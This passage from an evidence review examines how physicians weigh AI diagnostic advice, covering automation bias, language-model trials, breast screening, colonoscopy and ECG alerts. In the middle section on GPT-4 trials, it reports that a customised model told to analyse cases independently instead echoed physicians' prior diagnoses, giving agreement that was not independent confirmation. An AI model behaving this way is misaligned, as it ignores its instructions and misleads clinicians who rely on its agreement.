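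The INSEAD researchers fitted a similar model to their data to estimate how large the rational reduction should have been. The reduction they observed was about 2.6 times as large. In the invented example, the rational reduction is 0.083, so one 2.6 times as large would be about 0.217, which is more than the history was worth. The real figures depend on how informative the images, the AI and the histories were, but the example shows that a reduction of this size can eliminate the whole benefit.

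The radiologists remained active while they worked, but they engaged less with the history, and their assessments stayed closer to the AI's prediction. The researchers conclude that the AI changed where the radiologists focused rather than how hard they worked.

An error would be difficult to catch in an experiment that counts changed answers if the physician never formed the correct judgement. A radiologist who barely reads the patient's history never forms the judgement it would have led her to, so she has no correct judgement to abandon. Similarly, a physician who sees the AI's estimate of 69% before examining the patient may not look for the sign that would have lowered it to 31%.

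The loss appeared in both clear and ambiguous cases, and in every group of radiologists except the most skilled. The researchers therefore doubt that a simple rule for choosing which cases or radiologists get the AI would remove the loss.

Other teams still have to confirm the result. The set-up closely resembles that of Agarwal and colleagues, whose data Martin has already reused, so it would be unwise to count the two papers as independent evidence unless they use different readings. A judgement can also match a well-informed benchmark and still be wrong about the patient.

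### Too little weight on average, too much in some cases

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that radiologists, on average, give the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight they should. This average can be consistent with the experiments in which physicians surrender correct answers. A radiologist who ignored the AI in three cases out of four and adopted its figure in the fourth would have an average weight of roughly a quarter. She would waste most of the good advice and still go badly wrong whenever the AI erred in a case where she adopted its figure.

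In the dermatology study, the same group of physicians both rejected CORA's correct advice and gave up correct answers for its wrong ones. In 171 of the 736 answers, CORA was right and the physician was wrong at first, and physicians rejected its advice in 61 of these. In another 48, CORA was wrong and the physician was right at first, and physicians gave up the correct answer in 17. We calculate from these counts that CORA alone was right in 644 cases, whereas the physicians ended up right in 608. They would have scored higher by always accepting CORA's answer, so by that measure they trusted it too little, even though they gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where they were right at first and CORA was wrong.

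If physicians had trusted the AI more, they would have accepted some of the 61 correct answers they rejected, but they would also have given up some of the 31 correct judgements they kept. They needed a better way to tell when the AI was right. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports a similar mixture of too much and too little trust for a language model that reasons without outside tools. Physicians trusted a wrong output in 67 cases and distrusted a correct one in 37.

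In routine care, too, physicians can be wrong to reject the AI's advice. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham studied, radiologists agreed with 84.1% of the AI's positive results for pulmonary embolism and 97.2% of its negative ones. Sometimes they diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found. In 54% of the follow-up scans in these cases, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses were probably false alarms, but others may have been correct, since treatment can clear a clot in that time. Patients who have a second scan also may not be typical.

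#### Planted and natural errors

Wrong advice led physicians to abandon a correct judgement less often in two of the experiments that used an AI's own mistakes than in the heatmap study, which used planted errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without AI. The AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. With its help, the pathologists corrected 477 diagnoses. They also got 32 wrong that they had got right without it, and in 12 of those they adopted the AI's error.

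| Study | Source of the errors | How often the AI was wrong | Wrong advice that displaced a correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesapane and colleagues, AI shown second, no heatmap | Planted | 30% or more | 61 of 180 (34%) |
| Chanda and colleagues | Natural | 12.5% | 17 of 92 (18%) |
| Lung pathology trial | Natural | 2.3% | 12 of 120 (10%) |

The tasks vary too much for the table to show that planting the errors caused the difference. Natural errors are not always less damaging, either. In the pilot study by Chen and colleagues, the commercial AI's own misses cut the median reader's detection of those cancers by 32 percentage points. Still, there is reason to expect a difference, because natural errors tend to fall on difficult cases. In 44 of the 92 cases CORA got wrong, the physician was also wrong and so had no correct judgement to abandon. When researchers plant errors in ordinary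 cases, physicians are more likely to have a correct judgement to abandon.

A natural error by the AI can also do harm when it agrees with the physician's own error. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated what percentage of a tissue sample was tumour. When the AI's recommendation matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate, it reinforced the mistake, an effect the researchers call false confirmation. Time pressure weakened this effect. An experiment that counts only abandoned judgements would miss this harm, because the physician's answer stays the same.

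Total harm also depends on how often the AI is wrong, and errors that researchers didn't plant are rare. In the lung pathology trial, the pathologists corrected about 15 diagnoses for every correct one they abandoned. That ratio would be very different with an AI that was wrong as often as the planted suggestions were.

#### Novices and experts

In most of these studies, inexperienced physicians follow wrong advice more often than experienced ones. Dratsch and colleagues scored how far radiologists followed suggestions that were too high on the BI-RADS scale. The average score was 4.0 for the inexperienced, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. In the first row of the heatmap study's results, the least experienced radiologists were misled in 41.7% of cases (25 of 60 readings) and the most experienced in 30.0% (18 of 60), but each group had only two radiologists.

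Part of this difference is reasonable. The physician who was right in 750 of 1,000 cases should have expected the AI to be right in 75% of their disagreements, while a novice who is right in 600 should expect it to be right in 86%. The novice therefore has more reason to defer to the AI, and she will lose more when its advice is bad and gain more when it is good. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a study by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which annotated advice on chest X-rays significantly improved the accuracy of internal medicine and emergency physicians but helped radiologists only slightly.

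Experts may also be better at judging the advice itself. In the study of boxes and similar images, physicians with more expertise in the task saw a large difference in usefulness between right and wrong advice, while those with less expertise saw a smaller one, according to RSNA.

#### Order of presentation

There is only weak evidence that physicians do better when they commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. In the heatmap study, wrong suggestions misled radiologists 65 times when shown before they gave their own answer and 61 times when shown after, a difference that chance could easily explain. The dermatologists wrote down their answers before seeing CORA's, but they still gave up more than a third of the correct ones that CORA contradicted.

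*AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians diagnosed more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Because the AI's advice was mostly good, this result does not show which order better helps physicians resist bad advice.

The order in which physicians see the evidence and the AI's advice may matter more for contextual information than for images. A radiologist has the same mammogram to read whether she looks at it before or after the AI's suggestion. A physician at the bedside has to find her evidence, and if she examines the patient before seeing the AI's estimate, she at least has her own findings to weigh against it.

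## Do physicians with AI diagnose better than either alone?

In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, 37 of the 46 physicians became more accurate after consulting the AI system CORA, and only one became less accurate. But CORA alone still answered more of the study's questions correctly than the physicians did with its help.

Writers on medical AI often confuse these two comparisons. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that clinical practice needs the first, physician with AI against physician alone, because hospitals use AI to support physicians. That is reasonable for a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI. The second comparison, physician with AI against whichever of the two does better alone, tests for complementarity. A hospital needs it to judge whether a physician's review improves or worsens the AI's answers.

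A physician can make the best possible use of an AI's advice and still not achieve complementarity. In the earlier example, the physician was right in 750 of 1,000 cases and the AI in 900, and she did best by accepting all of the AI's answers. She then did only as well as the AI alone, although at least one of them was right in 975 cases. To gain any of the 75 cases in which only she was right, she would have needed some clue that the AI was wrong.

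### Reviews of many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments on people working with AI at many kinds of task. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than either alone when the people had been more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI had been more accurate. This may be because people who are better at a task are also better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

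This comparison is slightly biased against the combination. In a small experiment, whichever scores higher alone, the person or the AI, has probably had some good luck, so the combination is compared with an inflated score. The average also includes many tasks outside medicine.

Medical reviews seem more favourable, partly because many of them report the first comparison. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, which covers 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most of the studies reported benefits for human-AI teams, usually on short-term measures of task performance. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* goes further and claims there is growing evidence that such teams can outperform either member alone. But Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that teams outperformed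 both the clinician and the AI less often than expected, although AI generally improved the clinicians' performance.

### Trials with GPT-4

The best-known trial of a language model in diagnosis found little benefit of either kind. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work with or without ChatGPT, using GPT-4. Both groups could use conventional resources such as Google and UpToDate, a medical reference service. They had an hour for up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been made public, so GPT-4 could not have learned them in training.

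For each case, the physician named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8, so GPT-4 could have produced a useful gain or a small loss. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, but it went through the six cases only three times, with a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand.

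GPT-4's score of 92% is the share of points it earned, not the share of diagnoses it got right. Each case was worth 19 points: three for plausible diagnoses, 12 for the findings for and against them, two for the final diagnosis and two for the next steps. A language model can write long lists of findings in seconds, while a physician with an hour for six cases has to type them. The physicians may therefore have lost points for brevity as well as for poor reasoning.

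*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same six cases and scoring with 70 physicians, but gave them a customised version of GPT-4. The physicians pasted in the whole case, so they didn't have to decide what to ask. The model gave its own assessment and listed where it agreed and disagreed with the physician's. Physicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the physicians with AI.

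The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI's opinion, so their rise to 82% includes any benefit from looking at the case a second time. This doesn't affect the comparison with the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first, because they were a separate, randomly assigned group.

The physicians' own opinions also influenced the AI. In a sample of cases where physicians entered their assessment along with the case, the AI's list included all three of their diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen an assessment. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently first, but it evidently didn't. Its agreement with an assessment it has already seen is therefore not independent confirmation of the physician's diagnoses.

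GPT-4 also helped physicians decide how to care for patients. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial from the same three institutions as Goh and colleagues' trial. In it, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about five written cases, and experts had agreed on the scoring in advance. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) but spent about two minutes longer on each case. This trial tested decisions about care, so it doesn't contradict the weak result for diagnosis.

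### Trials with newer models

These trials used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and has replaced several times since, so they are a poor guide to how accurate AI is now. But physicians using newer models still tend to diagnose better than physicians alone and worse than the models alone.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested GPT-5 with 97 participants from nine countries, three quarters of them kidney specialists. Participants gave up to three diagnoses for each of up to ten difficult cases. Their answers included the right diagnosis 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% with it. GPT-5 alone achieved 77.1%.

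The participants with AI answered each case before and after seeing GPT-5's suggestion, and their accuracy rose from 25.4% to 57.5%. That 32-point gain is probably larger than the true benefit. Random assignment should have made the two groups about equally good unaided, but the AI group's first answers were 12 points less accurate than the other group's answers. The AI group may have been weaker by chance, or may have put less effort into their first answers because they knew help was coming. The 20-point difference between the AI group's final accuracy and the other group's accuracy is a safer estimate, though it would be too low if the AI group was weaker.

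When a participant was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, the participant corrected the answer in 85 of 178 cases (48%). Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 was also right, so this figure does not show how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement. Still, participants ended up with far more wrong answers by rejecting good advice (93) than by accepting bad advice (1).

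The table below compares the language model trials that tested physicians alone, the AI alone, and physicians with the AI. The last column shows how much physicians improved with the AI, as a share of the gap between physicians alone and the AI alone.

| Trial | Model | What it measured | Physician alone | Physician with AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | Reasoning score (median) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
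| Everett and colleagues, AI first | Customised GPT-4 | Reasoning score (mean) | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | Customised GPT-4 | Reasoning score (mean) | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Chanda and colleagues | CORA, using Llama-4 Scout | Multiple-choice accuracy | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 71% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | Right diagnosis among three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

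The first three rows suggest that how physicians use a model matters as much as which model they use. The cases, the scoring, the physicians' unaided scores and the AI's score were all nearly the same. But physicians closed most of the gap between their unaided scores and the AI's when the software received the full case every time, and very little when they had to write their own prompts. The physicians in the later trial had also used language models more, which may explain some of the difference.

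In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who diagnosed radiology cases with a language model's advice did better overall than those without it, but the gain depended heavily on the format of the advice. Accuracy was 5.0 percentage points higher with a standard answer and 2.5 points higher with a list of possible diagnoses, but neither difference was statistically significant.

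*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, concludes that AI has improved physicians' performance in narrow detection tasks but not in open-ended diagnosis. Its conclusion about open-ended diagnosis is based on the trial by Goh and colleagues, which it calls the only randomised trial of its kind. But journals had already published trials by Everett and colleagues and by Bentegeac and colleagues, both of which found significant gains. Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, in which physicians trained to use AI scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one.

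#### Advice that physicians left out

Physicians and AI can have complementary knowledge even when physicians with AI do worse than the AI alone. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians write plans for six cases each, based on written questions that Stanford physicians had sent to specialists. Each physician did two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they chose. Using specialists' ratings of thousands of possible actions, an automated grader scored each plan on how many of its recommendations were appropriate and how many of the necessary actions it included, giving more weight to errors that could cause serious harm.

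Physicians scored higher when they could use AI, but many AI models alone scored higher still. In the chat records, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the physicians left out of their plans. If each physician had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plan, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' plans and GPT-5.4's advice.

No physician produced those combined plans. GPT-5.4's advice also came from short chats, averaging 1.8 exchanges, and the model might have done better with a fuller prompt. The grader probably overcounted the physicians' omissions too, because it often marked an action as missing if the plan only implied it. But strict grading doesn't explain why adding the physicians' own ideas improved on GPT-5.4's advice, so the physicians must have included some useful actions that the AI had not suggested.

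### Prostate scans

The same ordering appears with images. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, asked eight radiologists to look for clinically significant prostate cancer on MRI scans. The researchers trained a neural network to serve as the AI and used biopsy results as the reference standard for every test patient. In the first round, each radiologist diagnosed 75 patients, then saw the AI's diagnosis and could change her answer. In the second round, at least a month later, she saw her own and the AI's earlier results, then diagnosed 100 patients with the AI's diagnosis visible from the start.

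| | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI | AI alone | Majority vote of the eight with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, AUROC | 0.674 | 0.701 | 0.730 | 0.771 |
| First round, accuracy | 63.2% | 66.2% | 69.3% | 73.3% |
| Second round, AUROC | – | 0.732 | 0.790 | 0.783 |
| Second round, accuracy | – | 69.6% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Half of the patients in the second round were new, so the higher figures in that round don't show that the radiologists had improved. For the 50 patients in both rounds, the radiologists' AUROC with AI was 0.711 in the first round and 0.708 in the second, while the AI's was 0.763.

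Most of the first-round accuracy gap between the radiologists with AI and the AI alone came from cases where they overruled it. On average, a radiologist initially disagreed with the AI on 22.6 patients and changed her answer for 4.6 of them. Of the 18 patients for whom she kept her own answer, she was right about 8 (44%) and the AI was right about the other 10. If she had accepted the AI's answer for all 18, she would have made two more correct diagnoses, which would have closed 2.7 percentage points of the 3.1-point gap.

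That policy would only have made her about as accurate as the AI. To do better, she would have had to identify the 8 patients on whom the AI was wrong. A majority vote of all eight radiologists, each using AI, was right on only three more of the 75 patients than the AI in the first round, and on one fewer in the second. Few hospitals could have eight radiologists read every scan.

The study's estimates are also less precise than reported. To calculate the margins of error, Chen and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 400 from their data, although the first round had only 75 patients, 23 of them with significant cancer. They give the AI's AUROC as 0.730, plus or minus about 0.04, but a standard formula for that number of patients gives a margin of about 0.13. The ordering was the same in both rounds, which is better evidence than any single significance test.

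Physicians with AI sometimes do better than either alone, and two of the clearer examples come from pathology. In *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Significantly Improves Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies by Pathologists* (2020), pathologists graded how aggressive prostate cancers looked under the microscope. With AI, their median performance was higher than that of the AI alone. Chen and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Steiner and colleagues in which pathologists with AI detected the spread of breast cancer better than either did alone. They note that the pathologists in that study raised no false alarms on their own. The combination may have worked for this reason, because a pathologist who can reliably recognise cancer once shown the right spot can accept the AI's true findings and reject its false ones. A physician can't check a language model's suggestion of a rare disease as easily.

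### Who gains

Beginners can gain a great deal from a good AI. In the trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases, and their first choice was right 77.5% of the time with a language model and 32.4% without one. For a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model were right and none without it were. But much of this gain may reflect the model's accuracy, because a student who knows little about a disease can improve her score just by copying its answers.

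Qualified physicians who are less skilled or less experienced do not reliably gain more from AI. Goh and colleagues found no clear difference in benefit between residents, who are still in specialist training, and fully trained physicians. Bentegeac and colleagues found no clear difference by experience, specialty or how often participants used language models. Both trials were too small to rule out such differences.

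In a larger test, described by Martin, Yu and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. They found that unaided performance did not consistently predict who would benefit from AI. Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and earlier use of AI tools did not predict this any better.

Simple analyses can make it look as if the weakest physicians gain most from AI. A radiologist who happens to do badly on the X-rays she reads without AI will look unskilled, and she will probably do better on her next reading even if the AI has no effect. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another. Martin measured each radiologist's skill without using the patient whose result he was trying to predict.

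Martin studied all 227 radiologists, looking at their accuracy together with how well they judged it. He compared each radiologist's average confidence in their unaided yes-or-no answers with how often those answers were right. A radiologist who is 96% confident on average and right 90% of the time has a gap of 6 points. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those with smaller gaps gained more from AI, and among those with similar gaps, the less accurate gained more.

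A gap one standard deviation smaller than average was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points, or about one more correct answer in 200. Accuracy one standard deviation below average was associated with an extra gain of 0.69 points. These differences are large compared with the average gain of 0.52 points, but they would be too small to notice easily in one radiologist's work.

It makes sense that radiologists who judge their own accuracy well would gain more, because they should know better when they need advice. But Martin's measure is crude. A radiologist who is overconfident about half her cases and equally underconfident about the rest has a gap of zero, although she judges poorly when she is right. When Martin used a measure that compares confidence with accuracy at ten levels of confidence, the association was weaker and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24).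 Neither association was significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists. The results also don't show that teaching a radiologist to judge her accuracy better would make the AI more useful.

### How written cases favour the AI

Most of these trials used written cases, in which someone had already gathered the history, examination findings and test results and removed most of the irrelevant material. In practice, a physician has to decide what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order. Goh and colleagues caution that clinicians had selected and summarised the information in their cases. The "AI alone" score therefore depended on the clinicians who examined the patients and the people who wrote up the cases.

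Written cases also remove the physician's main advantage over the AI, which is contextual information that it lacks. When both read the same page, she can improve on the AI's answer only by reasoning better from the same facts. A written case would include the bedside sign that the AI lacked in the earlier example. The prostate study has the same limitation, because the radiologists and the AI worked from the same images.

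There is some evidence that AI does less well on realistic tasks. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review in *Nature Medicine* by S. F. Chen and colleagues, which found that language models outperformed humans in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic or the clinicians more experienced. Wu and colleagues changed case details that should not have affected the advice, and every model they tested did worse.

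The objection applies most strongly to the finding that AI alone beats physicians with AI. It applies less to the finding that physicians do better with AI than without it, although a physician who has to enter the facts herself may leave out something important and get worse advice. Written cases can also understate what AI could contribute, because in practice it could search years of old records that no physician has time to read.

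Missing context can't fully explain these results. In the nephrology trial, participants had the same facts as GPT-5 and still rejected about half of the suggestions that would have fixed their errors. In the chest X-ray experiment, many radiologists had a clinical history that the AI lacked, but the AI's predictions still didn't reduce their average error. A fairer test of whether physicians and AI complement each other would let the physician gather her own evidence and give the AI only what she enters or what is already in the record, as some trials with real patients do.

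## Do patients fare better when physicians use AI?

Unlike trials with written cases, trials in live care can follow patients after the diagnosis. A better diagnosis helps a patient only if it changes her treatment and the new treatment works better. Few trials of medical AI have checked whether this happens. Topol's *When medical AI is lifesaving* describes a review of the 88 randomised trials of medical AI published by spring 2024. Most measured intermediate results, such as whether a physician found a polyp, and none had a reduction in deaths as its main goal.

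### What a trial can measure

An endpoint is the result a trial compares between its groups. Endpoints in trials of diagnostic AI can be ranked roughly by how closely they reflect what matters to patients.

| Endpoint | Example | How it can improve without helping patients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of diagnoses that match the reference standard | The corrected diagnosis leads to the same treatment |
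| Detection rate | Cancers found per 1,000 women screened | The extra cancers would never have caused symptoms |
| Treatment given | Share of patients who receive a drug | The extra patients don't need the drug |
| Complications | Strokes, or treatments that fail | Only the mildest complications become rarer |
| Death | Deaths from any cause within 90 days | Survivors may still have suffered from needless treatment |

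The first three are surrogate endpoints, measured results that stand in for what matters to patients. Researchers use them because they occur often and appear quickly. For example, researchers can count polyps on the day of the examination, but they may need to follow many thousands of patients for years to count deaths from bowel cancer.

A higher detection rate may not mean that patients fare better, because some of the extra cases may be overdiagnosis, the detection of disease that would never have harmed the patient. Suppose physicians screen 20,000 women without AI and find 100 cancers, and 20 of these women die of the disease within ten years. Physicians with AI screen a similar group of 20,000 women and find 130 cancers. The 30 extra tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, so 20 women still die.

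The detection rate has risen by 30%, and ten-year survival among diagnosed women has risen from 80% to 85% (110 of 130). But no woman lives longer, and 30 women have had treatment they didn't need.

The initial detection rates would be the same whether the 30 extra tumours were dangerous or overdiagnosed. Over time, dangerous tumours that physicians miss in the group without AI cause symptoms, so the number of cancers found in that group catches up. Overdiagnosed tumours never cause symptoms, so the gap remains unless a later screening finds them. Finding a dangerous tumour earlier saves a life only if early treatment works better than late treatment.

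### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also advised the radiologists on individual cases by helping them find suspicious areas.

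The main endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and physicians diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. These cancers tend to be more aggressive and are more often fatal than those found at screening, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. Their rate is also a better endpoint than the detection rate, because finding harmless tumours raises the detection rate without preventing interval cancers.

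*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The detection rates and workload in the table come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
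| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse than standard reading, which the researchers defined in advance as an increase in interval cancers of no more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading therefore met this criterion, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the announcement from Lund University, which ran the trial, has the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases". There were fewer cases with AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

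The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding more harmless tumours would raise it even if the number of interval cancers stayed the same. If the AI group had had the other group's interval-cancer rate, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so extra detection alone accounts for more than half of the increase.

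In two groups of about 53,000 women each, these rates amount to about 74 more cancers found at screening with AI and about 11 fewer interval cancers. The drop in interval cancers therefore doesn't account for most of the extra cancers found. AI probably found some of the others earlier than the next screening would have, and some may never have caused harm.

An expert panel took a more favourable view in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. It saw a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is somewhat reassuring, since an invasive tumour is more likely to become dangerous than one confined to the milk ducts. But a slow-growing, harmless tumour would also be small and would not have spread.

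The characteristics of the interval cancers are another reason for optimism. The AI group had fewer that were invasive (75 against 89), fewer that had reached stage T2 or higher (38 against 48), and fewer that were not luminal A, the subtype that generally has the best prognosis (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the trial's three analyses had overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an endpoint.

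The reduction in workload is much more certain than the effect on health. Radiologists did 44% less reading, and specificity was the same in both groups, so the lower workload did not lead to more false alarms. A screening programme that is short of radiologists could benefit even if the AI prevented no deaths.

The trial compared two ways of organising a screening programme, so it does not show that radiologists weigh an AI's advice well. The gain in detection may have come from the marks on the images, from sending the riskiest examinations to two readers, or from readers looking harder at examinations they knew to be high-risk. Detection could have improved overall even if radiologists combined the AI's advice with their own judgement poorly in many cases.

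*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* suggests a limit to what a better AI can add under such a reading rule. In this retrospective study, an older version of a commercial AI gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers. The update made the AI better at recognising cancers that radiologists had already found, which improves its accuracy more than it helps them find additional cancers. Some interval cancers can't be seen on the earlier mammogram, so no AI could flag them all.

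### Polyp detection during colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a physician passes a camera through the large bowel and removes the polyps she finds. Some of them are adenomas, which can develop into cancer. Detection software analyses the video as she works and marks possible polyps on her screen. Its advice concerns one spot at a time, and she can check it immediately by looking there.

Most trials measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the physician finds at least one adenoma. The first two rows below show trials described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, and the third shows a meta-analysis reported by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

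| Evidence | Patients | Detection rate with AI | Detection rate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repici and colleagues | 685 | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,058 | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| Meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials | More than 36,000 | 44.7% | 36.7% |

Patients of physicians with higher adenoma detection rates tend to be better protected from bowel cancer. But AI may not give the same protection when it raises a physician's rate. A physician whose rate is high without AI may inspect the bowel more slowly and clean it more thoroughly, and so find dangerous growths as well as small ones. AI could raise a physician's rate just by pointing out tiny adenomas, few of which would ever become cancer.

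The trials suggest that much of the gain is of this kind. In the trial by Repici and colleagues, the gain was concentrated in adenomas smaller than 10 mm. In the meta-analysis, 22 trials reported advanced growths, meaning cancers and the adenomas most likely to become cancer. Physicians in those trials found advanced growths in 12.7% of patients when they used AI and 11.5% when they did not. That is 12 more patients in every 1,000, compared with 80 more for adenomas of any kind. The smaller gain was still statistically significant and is probably more important for patients.

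AI also leads physicians to remove more polyps that pose almost no risk. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, most of which never become cancer. Removing them exposes patients to risk and anxiety, and a laboratory has to examine the tissue.

Nobody yet knows whether the software prevents cancer. In 2025 the American Gastroenterological Association declined to recommend for or against it, because the evidence of its effect on bowel cancer cases and deaths was too uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* presents ACCEPT, a large ongoing study, as a way to determine whether higher detection leads to fewer cancers and deaths.

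Even the gain in detection doesn't always appear in routine care. Zhou describes a three-month trial of the software at her own institution, Stanford. Physicians found adenomas in 40.1% of patients when they used AI and 41.8% when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Her unit stopped using the software. The comparison was not randomised, so differences between the patients could have hidden a benefit.

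### Heart alerts in Taiwan

One large randomised trial has found that an AI alert reduced deaths. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports the trial, which included 39 physicians and 15,965 patients at two hospitals in Taiwan. The AI analysed each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and estimated the risk of death. For patients in the alert group, physicians received a report and a warning if the risk was high. The other patients received conventional care.

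Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference of seven deaths per 1,000 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients died, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), so the data are compatible with a reduction in the death rate of anywhere from 1% to 30%.

The pattern of the results suggests that the alerts had a real effect. An alert can only save patients for whom it goes off, and most of the reduction was among patients with high-risk ECGs, for whom the hazard ratio was 0.69. High-risk patients in the alert group also received more intensive care than those in the other group.

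In one secondary result, among patients with high-risk ECGs, 0.2% of the alert group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% of the other group. An effect this large is hard to believe, because very few medical treatments prevent more than nine deaths in ten, and the confidence interval is extremely wide (0.01 to 0.56). Death from any cause is a more reliable endpoint, partly because nobody has to judge what a patient died of.

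According to the trial's report, it is not yet clear exactly how the alerts saved lives. The AI warned physicians about a patient's risk of death but didn't give a diagnosis, so they had to find out for themselves what was wrong. One plausible explanation is that the alerts showed physicians which patients to reassess, and they then found the evidence they needed. The alerts may also have given physicians mostly new information, since they can't normally read a risk of death directly from an ECG.

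The researchers randomised patients rather than physicians, so a physician could have had patients in both groups. If the alerts drew the physician's attention, or an intensive care bed, away from a patient in the other group, the trial would overstate what a hospital gains by using alerts for everyone. We can't rule this out from the published results. The results also don't include how often physicians responded to false alarms or ignored correct ones, so they show that this alert was useful, but not that physicians gave it the right weight.

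### Why sepsis alerts are hard to judge

An early warning of sepsis could plausibly save lives in the same way, because treatment with antibiotics is urgent. But the sepsis studies described earlier measured how well a score ranks patients and how much earlier it flags sepsis than physicians suspect it. *Augmentation or erosion?* likewise bases its assessment of sepsis software on an external test of one model, which had an AUROC of 0.63. Such a test doesn't measure whether patients survive more often or how many an alert has harmed.

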